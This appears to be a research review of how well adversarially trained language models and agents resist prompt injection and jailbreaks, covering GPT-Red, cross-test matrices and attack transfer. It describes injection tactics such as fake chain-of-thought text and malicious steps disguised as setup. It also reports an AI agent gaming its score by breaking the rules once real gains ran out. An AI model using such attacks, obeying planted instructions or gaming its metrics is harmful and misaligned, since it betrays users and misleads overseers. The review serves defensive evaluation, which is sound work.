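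In the main scenario, the attacker wants Gemini to send a user's private information to a stranger. The attacker doesn't know the information or exactly what the user has said, so it practises on invented conversations and secrets. Google then measures how well the finished injection works on conversations and secrets the attacker hasn't seen. This is a sensible way to test whether an attack that criminals could send to many people at once would work on new users, but it doesn't test whether Gemini resists new kinds of injection.

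Shi and colleagues found that adversarial training can make a model harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities. They claim only that the training improves resistance to known attacks. Since nobody can list every possible attack, they argue that developers can't call such a model truly robust and need defences outside the model too.

They also found that models which follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, and warn against mistaking a lack of ability for security. The Llama agent tested by He and colleagues may be an example. With no defence in place, TAP succeeded against it on only 7.5% of the 40 tasks, compared with 40% for Qwen3.6-27B. But the Llama agent could complete only 40% of its users' ordinary tasks, while the Qwen agent could complete 94%. Comparing a hardened model with its own earlier version avoids most of this problem, if the training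 hasn't made it less capable.

### Why some defenders generalise better

A narrow training attacker is only part of the explanation, because the same attacks can produce very different defenders. Xhonneux and colleagues trained models against an attack that directly changes the numbers representing each word inside the model. No real user could carry out this attack, but it is much faster than searching for new text. They used it with two training methods, CAT, which resembles R2D2's training, and CAPO. CAPO trains the model to prefer a refusal over a harmful reply by a set margin. This margin is measured relative to the original model, which discourages the trained model from changing more than necessary.

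The table shows attack success rates on 40 harmful requests, and the share of 40 harmless requests that each model answered.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 87.5% | 90% | 100% |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% |
| | CAPO | 20% | 7.5% | 64% |
| Phi-3-mini | None | 25% | 40% | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% |

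The two versions of Mistral-7B were about equally robust to GCG, but PAIR succeeded far less often against the version trained with CAPO, partly because that version refused more. For Phi-3-mini, CAPO was better on every measure. The training attack was the same, so the difference must come from how the models learned from it.

While developing RETA, He and colleagues found something similar. Training on RL-Hammer's narrow set of attacks had left their agent more vulnerable to the unseen InjecAgent family. They repeated the supervised training with reasoning added to the examples, in which the agent checks whether its next action follows from the user's request. The average failure rate on unseen fixed attacks fell from 19.6% to 4.2%. Against a genetic search on 40 tasks, the failure rate was 57.5% with no defence, 40.0% after the original training and 27.5% with the added reasoning. The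 agent also recovered some of the ordinary ability it had lost.

Reasoning may have helped despite the narrow training attacks because an agent that compares each action with its user's request doesn't need to recognise the attacker's technique. Reasoning didn't remove the need for varied training attacks, since the genetic search still succeeded on more than a quarter of the tasks. The lowest attack success rates in He and colleagues' work came from combining this kind of reasoning with more varied training attacks.

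R2D2's training had two flaws. All the attacks used one technique, and the loss function taught the model to produce a fixed refusal whenever that technique appeared. The defenders that generalised better usually had more demanding training goals, such as finishing the user's task despite the injection or answering harmless requests that resembled attacks. Those goals are harder to meet by reacting to superficial signs of an attack.

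None of the tests of these more successful defenders used a new attacker that had learned from many attempts against the finished model. PAIR, TAP and the genetic search all start again on each new case, and the models that write their attacks don't improve. He and colleagues suggest that PIPETTE's defenders may now be so robust that an attacker trained in the usual way would succeed too rarely to learn. Yin and colleagues solved the same problem with GPT-5.6 by training their attacker on easier models first, so that approach would be a natural next test for PIPETTE.

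## What does OpenAI's study of GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 establish?

OpenAI has published the largest case so far of training a model against an automated attacker, GPT-Red. It trained GPT-Red with roughly as much computation as it uses for the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. GPT-5.6 now resists nearly all of GPT-Red's attacks, and it has also become more robust to attacks less similar to those in its training. But the attacker that Yin and colleagues trained against increasingly robust models still often succeeded against two of the three versions of GPT-5.6.

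### How GPT-Red learned to attack

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. It has a terminal for writing files and code, and a tool that runs a draft attack on the defender and returns the result. Wallace and colleagues trained attacker and defenders together by repeating these steps:

1. Choose a scenario, meaning a conversation and a set of files, and choose one defender from a collection.
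2. Choose where the attack will go, such as the body of an email, and what the attacker wants, such as a stolen password. Show the attacker some context, usually including the user's latest message.
3. Let the attacker try drafts on the defender and revise them. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits one final attack, and the trial runs are thrown away.
4. Check that the attack is legitimate. An attacker that has changed something a real outsider couldn't reach gets a reward of zero.
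5. Insert the attack into the defender's work and let the defender carry on from there.
6. Reward the attacker if it achieved its goal, and the defender if it resisted and finished the user's task.
7. Update both models by reinforcement learning.

For indirect injections, neither side earns a reward when an attack fails but distracts the defender from its task. One side's loss is therefore not always the other's gain, so Liu and colleagues' proof about equilibria doesn't apply directly. The rules also limit the attacker to a single tool result or a few unprotected files, so the game would not include instructions split across several emails that the agent opens separately.

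When Wallace and colleagues used only one defender in early experiments, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. We would expect this because an attacker that has found one reliable trick gains nothing by looking for another. The researchers then used many defenders, including some that were very resistant to different types of attack. A trick that beats one of these may fail against another, so the attacker does better if it first probes each defender for weaknesses.

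To check this, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of the attacker against nine frozen defenders and replayed the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. The attacks didn't always work on the others, so they concluded that the attacker had tailored them. That is plausible, but the attacker could have tailored its attacks without using nine different techniques. KataGo's attackers won with small variations on a single strategy, and an attack on one language model might also fail against another because of minor details. Damianakis and Psounis point out that OpenAI judged the variety of GPT-Red's attacks by inspection, so nobody can compare it with the variety of other attackers' attacks.

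Another test matched attackers and defenders saved at different points in training. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones, whichever defender they faced. This is good evidence against cycling on the attacker's side, because if training had cycled through strategies as in rock-paper-scissors, some later attackers should have done worse against older defenders. But all the models came from the same line of training, so the test doesn't show how the attackers would do against defenders trained separately. Lanctot and colleagues' laser tag players did worst when paired with players from a separate run.

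Wallace and colleagues also tried training only the attacker. It became better mainly at beating the defender it trained against, and did worse against others. This specialization is a drawback in an attacker meant for general use, but it is useful for testing one finished model. The result suggests that GPT-Red, as a generalist, will miss some weaknesses that a specialist would find.

GPT-Red trained against earlier models, up to GPT-5.5, but not against GPT-5.6. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's training. In a test against GPT-5.6, GPT-Red can revise its draft attacks after seeing how the model responds, but its weights have never been updated on that model's failures. OpenAI's tests therefore don't include a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6.

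### The results, sorted by attacker

GPT-5.6 comes in three versions: Sol (the most capable), Terra, and Luna (the cheapest). The table lists OpenAI's main prompt injection results, starting with GPT-Red's attempts and ending with attacks written by people. In a *direct* injection, the user tries to override the developer's instructions, such as an instruction to keep a PIN secret.

| Attacks | Could the attacker respond to GPT-5.6? | Share that succeeded |
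|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, direct | Yes | 0.05% (Sol) |
| GPT-Red, indirect, in scenarios from a human competition | Yes | 2.94% to 3.77% |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks from a specialised OpenAI attacker | No | 4.1% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and held-out datasets and domains | No | 11% to almost 50% |
| Known attacks on search and function calling | No | 5.4% to 10.3% |
| Attacks by human contestants | No | 0% |

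The top two rows use GPT-Red, the training attacker, so they are the least independent results. They still have some value because GPT-Red is a capable opponent. Wallace and colleagues report that it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases in the competition's scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants. They caution that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't try.

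The 84% and the figure of under 4% aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. The 84% is a share of scenarios. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes a rate that divides successes by total queries to the defender. An attacker that broke every scenario on its 25th query would score 4%. Nothing suggests that GPT-Red did this, but an average per query doesn't show how many scenarios it eventually broke. The figures for the three versions come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), which also cautions that they aren't the probability of a breach in real use.

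A fake chain-of-thought attack plants text that imitates the defender's private reasoning, so that the defender treats the attacker's instruction as its own conclusion. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. An early version of GPT-Red discovered the technique, and the finished GPT-Red still uses it, so GPT-5.6 had very probably trained on similar attacks. The result shows that OpenAI repaired a serious known weakness, which matters outside its own tests because other researchers found the same technique independently.

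This was one of six benchmarks of direct injection on which Wallace and colleagues compared the two models. OpenAI's own attackers supplied five, and the sixth, Tensor Trust, comes from an online game in which people attack and defend passwords. GPT-5.6 improved on all six, but some of the attacks in one of OpenAI's sets exploit the program that judges the responses rather than the model. In one example, the developer forbids unusual symbols and the user asks for an answer in Chinese, which the judging program counts as a violation. OpenAI later improved the grading for its GPT-Red tests to remove these ambiguities.

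**Strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks.** The most informative of OpenAI's own tests are the ones that were hardest for GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues ranked some of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding, in which the model edits files and runs programs. During training, GPT-5.6's resistance to these held-out attacks rose above 50% on every set and reached 89% on the best.

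The rise is evidence that training generalises, because a model that had only memorised the weaker attacks shouldn't have improved on the stronger ones. The test also goes beyond most published experiments on smaller models. But Wallace and colleagues divided the attacks by strength, dataset and domain, not by technique, so GPT-Red probably used many of the same techniques in both halves. The test is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-5.6 would handle a technique that GPT-Red doesn't use.

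Failure rates of 11% to almost 50% are consistent with the much lower rates in the top rows, because the held-out attacks had already succeeded against some model, whereas GPT-Red's average includes all its unsuccessful attempts. Wallace and colleagues add that errors in the labels and rewards make a perfect score impossible on some of their tests. Still, these rates are a better guide than 0.05% to how GPT-5.6 handles a well-made attack.

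Sol resisted every known attack planted in connected services such as email, but only 91.0% of the stronger versions that OpenAI wrote for search and function calling. The two sets of attacks have largely the same form, so even for one general kind of attack, the failure rate can vary from zero to 9% depending on the test set.

The human attacks come from a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, apart from one that the judge had wrongly marked as a success. These are the most independent attacks in OpenAI's tests, but they are static, because the contestants wrote them against earlier models and never saw how GPT-5.6 responded.

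Results on another model suggest that a perfect score on old attacks can be weak evidence of robustness. Yin and colleagues tried a standard fixed attack on DeepSeek-v4-flash in AgentDyn, and it never worked. An attacker trained on other models succeeded within ten attempts in 95.4% of the same cases. One fixed template is a weaker test than a collection of attacks by inventive people, but both are static.

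### Did GPT-Red cause the improvement?

The comparisons with older models don't isolate the effect of GPT-Red. OpenAI had been training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors for some time before GPT-5.6, so comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 tests one version of the method against another. GPT-5.1 had no such training, but it differs from GPT-5.6 in many other ways.

It is unclear when the practice began, because the paper by Wallace and colleagues dates it to GPT-5.2 and the accompanying announcement dates it to GPT-5.3. The discrepancy matters because resistance to known attacks in connected services jumped from 64.9% for GPT-5.1 to 97.1% for GPT-5.2. That jump may be due to the method if a precursor of GPT-Red helped train GPT-5.2; otherwise, something else produced one of the largest improvements in the series.

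A smaller experiment gives better evidence that training the attacker along with the defender improves robustness. Wallace and colleagues trained a small GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model that wrote attacks without testing them, a frozen model that could test and revise its attacks, and an attacker trained by self-play. On held-out direct injections, the defender trained by self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust. However, the experiment covered only direct injection, and OpenAI supplied most of the test attacks.

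OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol against jailbreak attackers that adapt over several turns of conversation, and Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.6 had just become more cautious or better at spotting manipulation, we would expect it to have improved here too. The gains instead appear on the kinds of attack GPT-Red practiced most, which makes it more likely that the adversarial training caused them and suggests that they don't extend far beyond prompt injection. OpenAI considers its jailbreak results provisional because it is still changing the test.

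We also can't assume that GPT-Red's rates for the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol apply to the August one. In August 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a different model with the same name, while its coding agent kept the July model. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the report on the August models, Sol again resisted every attack in the prompt injection test, but that test uses known attacks on connected services.

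### OpenAI's case for real generalisation

OpenAI argues that a model that had merely learned GPT-Red's habits would be unlikely to improve on as many tests as GPT-5.6 did. These included attacks stronger than those in its training, a type of work it hadn't trained on, and attacks by people. Wallace and colleagues also report that GPT-5.6 kept its ordinary abilities and didn't start refusing legitimate requests, which rules out the easiest way to get a low attack success rate.

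The study makes a reasonable case for some generalisation, but it doesn't establish how much, because GPT-Red was the only attacker in these injection tests that could respond to GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness is far from solved, and that GPT-Red has had less training on images, conversations with several turns, and jailbreaks. They also note that their tests leave out the other protections around a deployed model, so a real attacker might succeed less often than GPT-Red did.

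### An attacker from outside OpenAI

The attacker from *Climbing the Hill* provides the strongest outside test. Yin and colleagues, at Pennsylvania State University and Purdue University, built it from a 4-billion-parameter model with no connection to GPT-Red. They trained it first against an easier model, then directly against Luna, and then against Terra. The table compares its success on AgentDyn with GPT-Red's average in OpenAI's tests of indirect injection.

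| Defender | Did Yin and colleagues' attacker train against it? | One attempt | Within ten attempts | GPT-Red, per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 69.6% | 93.8% | 2.94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Yes | 18.3% | 45.0% | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 2.9% | 7.3% | 3.77% |

GPT-Red's results rank Luna as the most robust of the three models and Sol as the least. Yin and colleagues found the opposite order, with much larger differences. Sol may have done well in their tests partly because their attacker hadn't trained against it. But the attacker had trained against both Luna and Terra, and Luna still failed nearly four times as often as Terra on a single attempt. Someone using GPT-Red's results to choose a model for an email agent could easily have picked Luna, the easiest to attack in Yin and colleagues' tests.

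For Luna and Terra, a low failure rate against GPT-Red didn't mean they would resist a new attacker. GPT-Red is far more capable than the 4-billion-parameter attacker that beat them, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain its low success rate. A better explanation is that the smaller attacker, unlike GPT-Red, had learned from these particular defenders. This explanation fits Wallace and colleagues' own finding about specialists and Timbers and colleagues' poker results.

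The difference between the two attackers' rates isn't an exact measure of the exploitability gap, because the scenarios weren't the same. The attackers' goals may also have mattered. GPT-Red's training goals included stealing private data and deleting files. In an example from Yin and colleagues, the attacker only wants the agent to post a compliment about a software project. The agent shouldn't follow a stranger's instructions in either case, but it may detect an obvious theft more easily.

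Other explanations for the attacker's high success rates fit the evidence less well, including the possibility that it exploited something peculiar to its training tasks. It trained only on AgentDyn's software development tasks, but within ten attempts it also succeeded against Luna in 97.0% of cases about daily life and 87.8% of those about shopping. Against Terra, the figures were 45.0% and 31.7%. On AgentDojo, which wasn't used to train the attacker, the version trained up to Luna succeeded against Luna in 72.5% of cases, and the version trained up to Terra succeeded against Terra in 29.9%.

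The researchers ran their main tests at a medium level of reasoning, while OpenAI used roughly the high setting, but this difference had little effect. When they raised Terra to high, the attacker's success rate within ten attempts fell from 45.0% to 43.6%.

### What the attacker learned

Successive versions of Yin and colleagues' attacker abandoned tactics that stopped working as the defenders improved. After training against GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, the attacker wrote emphatic commands that cancelled the user's request. After training against GPT-5-nano, it kept the user's request but claimed that another task had to come first and threatened consequences otherwise. Against Luna and Terra, it dropped most of the threats and rewrote the user's request as a calm list of steps that included one of its own.

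Yin and colleagues argue that robust models have learned to reject text that openly contradicts the user. An agent that receives the list of steps can carry out the attacker's task while still appearing to serve its user. If they are right, GPT-5.6 learned to recognise conflict with the user's request but not to check whether each step came from the user.

However, the technique may not have been new to GPT-5.6. In one example that Wallace and colleagues publish, GPT-Red disguises a malicious command as a setup step that the agent must complete before the user's program will run, and GPT-5.6 resists it. Luna and Terra may therefore have failed against variations on a familiar technique, as KataGo did. To find out, someone would have to label the techniques in GPT-5.6's training attacks and in the attacks that beat it.

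### Is Sol different?

The evidence on Sol is more favourable but less complete. The attacker's single-attempt success rate of 2.9% is close to GPT-Red's 3.77%. Yin and colleagues also found that Sol completed 75.0% of its users' tasks while under attack, which supports OpenAI's claim that the model didn't become safe by refusing tasks.

However, Sol's rate comes from an attacker trained on weaker related models. On the software development tasks, that attacker succeeded against Sol within ten attempts in 16.7% of cases. It learned to attack Terra from a starting rate of 6.1%, which is much lower, so it should also be able to start learning against Sol.

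Yin and colleagues didn't train the attacker against Sol, but they did train it against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. When its training had stopped at Terra, the attacker succeeded against Muse within ten attempts in 35.5% of cases. Further training against Muse raised this to 82.3%. Sol might be much harder to attack. Most of the attacker's successes against Sol were in software development, and it succeeded in only 2.5% of daily-life cases and 3.3% of shopping cases. Further training could therefore produce an attacker that is dangerous in software development but nearly harmless in other work.

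### The GPT-6 models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months after GPT-5.6 and again trained it against an automated attacker, following the GPT-Red approach. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to GPT-Red's indirect injections rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. The failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections. As with GPT-5.6, the test attacker is the training attacker or a closely related one. OpenAI stopped using its older sets of known injections because recent models scored nearly perfectly on them.

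OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks more independently. Half the prompts in each fixed set of jailbreaks came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adapt over several turns. It had kept these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the training attackers. Astra did better against them than earlier models, which gives OpenAI stronger evidence of generalisation than it had for GPT-5.6. The same design would work for prompt injection. OpenAI also worked on an external evaluation of prompt injection with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and ran the human competition.

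Yin and colleagues tested GPT-6 Luna, a smaller member of the new family, with an attacker they had trained against models up to GPT-5.6 Terra. Neither a standard fixed attack nor the attacker before training ever succeeded. The trained attacker succeeded in 21.4% of single attempts and within ten attempts in 47.3% of cases. It had succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna in 93.8% of cases. The newer model may therefore be more robust, but part of the difference could arise because the attacker had not trained against any GPT-6 model. The attacker succeeded often enough to begin training against GPT-6 Luna without training against easier models first.

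## What does the transfer of attacks between models reveal?

Tests with GPT-Red and with Yin and colleagues' attacker ranked the three versions of GPT-5.6 in opposite orders. A developer can look for such disagreements by testing every attacker against every defender and recording the attack success rates in a *cross-test matrix*, with a row for each attacker and a column for each defender.

Suppose a developer trains three copies of an email agent, each against a different attacker, and then tests all nine pairs. With invented numbers, the matrix might be:

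| Test attacker | Agent trained against A | Agent trained against B | Agent trained against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 55% | 9% |
| B | 4% | 1% | 3% |
| C | 60% | 65% | 5% |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows how often each agent's own training attacker succeeded against it. All three rates are low, and a developer who tested only with the training attacker would publish these. But the agent trained against A has learned little beyond how to resist A, since C still succeeds against it in 60% of cases. The agent trained against C has low rates against every attacker, which suggests broader robustness, although its rate on the diagonal is the highest of the three.

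B has a low success rate against every agent in the table, so it is probably a weak attacker. The developer can confirm this by running B against the original agent. The best evidence that the agent trained against C is robust is therefore A's 9% success rate against it, because A succeeded 55% of the time against another hardened agent.

The matrix also gives a lower bound on each agent's exploitability gap. If $M_{ij}$ is the success rate of attacker $i$ against the defender trained on attacker $j$, the gap is at least

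$$\max_i M_{ij}-M_{jj}$$

For the three agents, this comes to 58, 64 and 4 percentage points. The 4-point figure could still be far too small if the matrix lacks a good attacker.

A cell can also be low for reasons other than the defence under test. In *ACEA* (2026), Shen, Toyoda and Leung ran a deliberately minimal add-on defence for 30 rounds. All 30 attacks failed, but the defence blocked none of them, because the language model behind it refused them all unaided. Their platform also measures how well a blocked attack would have worked, so a tester can tell a weak attack from a dangerous one that the defence stopped.

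### Published cross-tests

*Active Attacks* (2025) fine-tuned a language model on the prompts from each of several attackers, then tested the resulting models against the other attackers. The paper's own attacker trains against a target that the researchers harden periodically, which forces it to keep finding new attacks. Models trained on its prompts blocked the other attackers, but more than 30% of its prompts usually got past models trained on the other attackers' prompts. Testing each model only against the attacker whose prompts it was trained on would not have shown this difference.

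An attacker's success rate against an unhardened model doesn't show how varied its attacks are or how well training on them would protect the model. In *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026), several attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against the original target, but one found 134 distinct attacks, many more than the rest. Training on its attacks also protected the target against many of the others.

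*AgentRedBench* (2026) changed only the attacker and kept the same defence, a detector trained on attacks that two Anthropic models wrote. The detector caught 99.2% of attacks by those models and 85.5% of attacks by GPT-5.4-mini, which had no part in the training. The paper takes this as evidence that the detector responds to an attack's content rather than its author's style. That seems mostly right, but the share of attacks the detector missed rose about eighteenfold, from 0.8% to 14.5%.

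### Replaying, reusing and retraining

An attack *transfers* when it succeeds against a defender other than the one it was found against. Researchers use the word for three different experiments:

- **Replaying** means sending the exact text of old attacks to a new defender.
- **Reusing** means having the same attacker write new attacks for the new defender, without updating the attacker's weights.
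- **Retraining** means letting the attacker keep learning from the new defender. This is a fresh-attacker test in which the attacker has a head start.

Results can differ greatly depending on whether researchers retrain the attacker. Yin and colleagues' attacker, for example, succeeded more than twice as often against Muse Spark 1.2 after they retrained it. Anyone who reports that attacks "didn't transfer" needs to say whether they retrained the attacker.

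Successful transfer is strong evidence against robustness. It shows that someone can exploit a weakness in the defender without having studied the defender, perhaps by developing the attack on a freely available model. It can also expose a faulty direct test, as when attacks developed against other image classifiers revealed gradient masking. Failed transfer shows only that those particular attacks don't work. A high value in the matrix can therefore raise the lower bound on the best attacker's success rate, but a low value doesn't change that bound.

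*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) gives an extreme example. It attacked four guard models, which screen content for safety, by altering harmless images so that the guards flagged them as unsafe. The altered images succeeded 75.6% to 85.9% of the time against the guard they were made for and 0.7% to 3.7% of the time against the others. Each guard therefore resisted nearly everything made for the other three and was still highly vulnerable. (The diagonal is high here because it pairs each attack with its intended target. In the email example, it pairs each defender with the attacker it learned to resist.)

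### Old attacks on new generations

Replaying a collection of old attacks is an easy way to check a new model. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) measured how much this check can miss, using four generations of Google's Gemma models. For each generation, Mitra used an evolutionary search to build a collection of jailbreaks, keeping the best one found for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. Mitra then replayed each collection on the other three generations.

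Between 12.3% and 33.7% of the attacks worked on the generation they were evolved for, but only 1.4% to 7.9% worked on a different one. Gemma 4, the newest and most robust generation, looked even safer when attacks evolved for Gemma 3 were replayed on it. Only 2.4% of those worked, compared with 12.3% of the attacks evolved for Gemma 4.

Gemma 3 is the more worrying case because it was easier to attack than its predecessor. The search succeeded 33.7% of the time against Gemma 3 and 19.0% against Gemma 2, and it succeeded more often against Gemma 3 in every run. Yet at most 6.7% of the attacks from any other generation worked on Gemma 3. A developer who replayed the attacks from Gemma 2 would have seen the success rate fall from 19.0% to under 7%, and could have wrongly concluded that Gemma 3 was more robust.

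Adversarial training on these attacks can't explain the low transfer, because Mitra created them after Google released the models. Gemma 1 resisted more than 90% of the attacks made for later generations, although 21.3% of the attacks made for it worked.

The experiment is small, with three runs per model, and it shows how much the judge matters. Transfer is strong evidence only if the attacks really succeeded, but the first version of the paper counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, which overstated transfer by 6 to 16 times. Even under the stricter rule, a larger judge agreed with only 34 of the 46 harmful verdicts that Mitra rechecked.

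### Attacks from a public competition

The competition behind OpenAI's test of human attacks also provides the largest transfer matrix for indirect prompt injection. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, the attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

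Dziemian and colleagues then replayed up to nine successful attacks for each model and scenario, 2,679 in total, on all 13 models and two others. The table shows some of the results.

| Attacks found against | Number of attacks | Success rate on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% on Opus 4.5, above 10% on every other model |
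| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat a robust model usually worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) had found that transfer between image classifiers could also be one-sided.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Selection could also make these attacks transfer more often. Many bad attacks succeed against a weak model, but only good ones succeed against a robust model, so the attacks that beat the robust model would be better on average. Contestants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model to use on another, which would inflate the transfer rates.

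Either way, attacks transfer worst from less robust models to more robust ones, which matters when testing a newly hardened model. GPT-5.6 had a perfect score on replays of the contestants' attacks. But if it is more robust than the models they attacked, as OpenAI's other results suggest, few of those attacks were likely to succeed even if GPT-5.6 had serious weaknesses of its own.

The mix of attacks affects the score too. Opus 4.5 failed against 2.5% of the full collection, but the collection contains 344 attacks found against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 found against Opus. Chance also affects the score, because Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack once per model. Some attacks failed even when rerun on the model they had originally succeeded against, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. A tester should repeat each attack several times before concluding that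 it doesn't transfer.

New attacks by humans would be more informative. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan, which ran the competition, launched another in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes.

### An attacker trained on someone else's model

An attacker reused against a new model is more likely to succeed than a replay of its old attacks, because it can write a new attack for each task. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), Nellessen and Kachman trained an attacker called Slingshot against an agent built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The agent had access to tools and private data. Slingshot had no tools and could only talk to the agent, trying to get it to do something it would normally refuse, such as revealing a customer's password.

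Nellessen and Kachman then reused Slingshot, without further training, on 11 other models. The table shows some of the results on 41 difficult tasks, with 100 attempts at each. The middle column gives the success rate of the same attacking model before training, with a prompt that contained no advice on how to attack.

| Defender | Before training | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, the training target | 0.5% | 67.0% |
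| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 56.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 20.0% | 39.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.1% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.4% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Slingshot succeeded more than three times as often against the hardened Meta-SecAlign-8B as against the ordinary Llama model it is based on. Nellessen and Kachman suggest that training against one threat may have weakened the model's general safety. The middle column supports this, because the hardened model already carried out forbidden requests far more often before the attacker had learned anything.

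However, Meta-SecAlign was built to protect against instructions planted in untrusted text that arrives through a separate channel. Nellessen and Kachman didn't use that channel because Slingshot acts as a user, so they didn't test that protection. Their result shows that the model's resistance to planted instructions didn't extend to a manipulative user.

The baselines in the middle column also matter for judging the other transfers. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was already 40.7% before Slingshot's training, which added only about 15 percentage points. Without that baseline, a reader could mistake the model's existing compliance for successful transfer.

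Slingshot's near-total failure against GPT-5 Nano is weak evidence of how that model would do against other attackers. PISmith often succeeded against the same model, though with indirect injections. Reused attackers can also succeed against commercial models. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) trained an attacker only against a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and its success rate averaged 81.5% across 12 models, including GPT-4o and Grok-4.

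Reuse can also distort comparisons between models. Gray Swan tested a model called Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that had trained against Claude models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore urges caution in comparing results across models. A model could look more robust than Claude only because Shade had never learned its weaknesses.

### Attack algorithms designed by AI agents

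A method for finding attacks can transfer between models even when the attacks it finds don't. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI agents 33 published attack algorithms, GCG and others like it, and asked the agents to design better ones.

In this experiment, the agents practised on a substitute task, forcing three small, unrelated models to output random sequences of text, and never worked on prompt injection. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so an algorithm can improve only by searching better.

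The researchers then ran the finished algorithms against Meta-SecAlign-70B, using planted text meant to make the model print a single word instead of doing its task. The best new algorithms succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the best published one succeeded on 82%, even after an automated search for its best settings. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the best new algorithm reached 92%.

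The algorithm stayed the same, but it used the defender's own gradient to search for a new string each time. This differs from a replay, and slightly from reusing Slingshot. Outsiders can't see a commercial model's gradient, so the result applies most directly to models with public weights. It also shows that a developer can run every published attack against a model and still underestimate the best attacker, since the agents mostly recombined and tuned known methods.

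*Claudini* argues that every new defence should at least be tested against this kind of automated research. When agents worked directly against an OpenAI model that screens for harmful content, their best algorithm succeeded on 80% of new queries, compared with 48% for the best published one. But the agents need supervision. After one ran out of real improvements, it started to game its score, for example by using longer strings than the rules allowed. The apparent gains didn't carry over to new queries.

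### Weaknesses in common

Even testing every attacker against every defender can miss a weakness that attackers and defender share because they were trained from the same base model. If that model was trained on very little text in some unusual format, the attackers may never write in that format, and all of them could have low success rates against a defender that is still vulnerable to it.

There is good evidence that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses from their base model. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that jailbreaks developed on a pretrained model can carry over to versions fine-tuned by others, especially if the attacker selects changes likely to survive fine-tuning. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) studied models that process both images and text. Images that jailbroke the base model often failed after full fine-tuning, which the paper says creates a "deceptive sense of safety".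 Attacks designed to transfer between similar models showed that the fine-tuned versions had still inherited the weaknesses.

These experiments show that the same attacks can work on related models. They don't show that an attacker misses the weaknesses it shares with its target. Slingshot offers only a hint that this happens. It started from a Qwen model but did better against DeepSeek and Gemini than against two of the other Qwen models, so a shared family was neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Liu and colleagues use one model as both attacker and defender, and Wallace and colleagues cross-tested attackers and defenders all from OpenAI, so neither study can distinguish a robust defender from one whose weaknesses the attacker misses because it shares them.

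A direct test would be to train two attackers of similar ability against the same finished defender, one built from the defender's base model and one from an unrelated model. If the unrelated attacker often succeeded where the related one failed, and the related one rarely succeeded where the unrelated one failed, a likely explanation would be a blind spot shared by the defender and the related attacker. Yin and colleagues' success against GPT-5.6 looks a little like this result, but their attacker also had the advantage of training on Luna and Terra.

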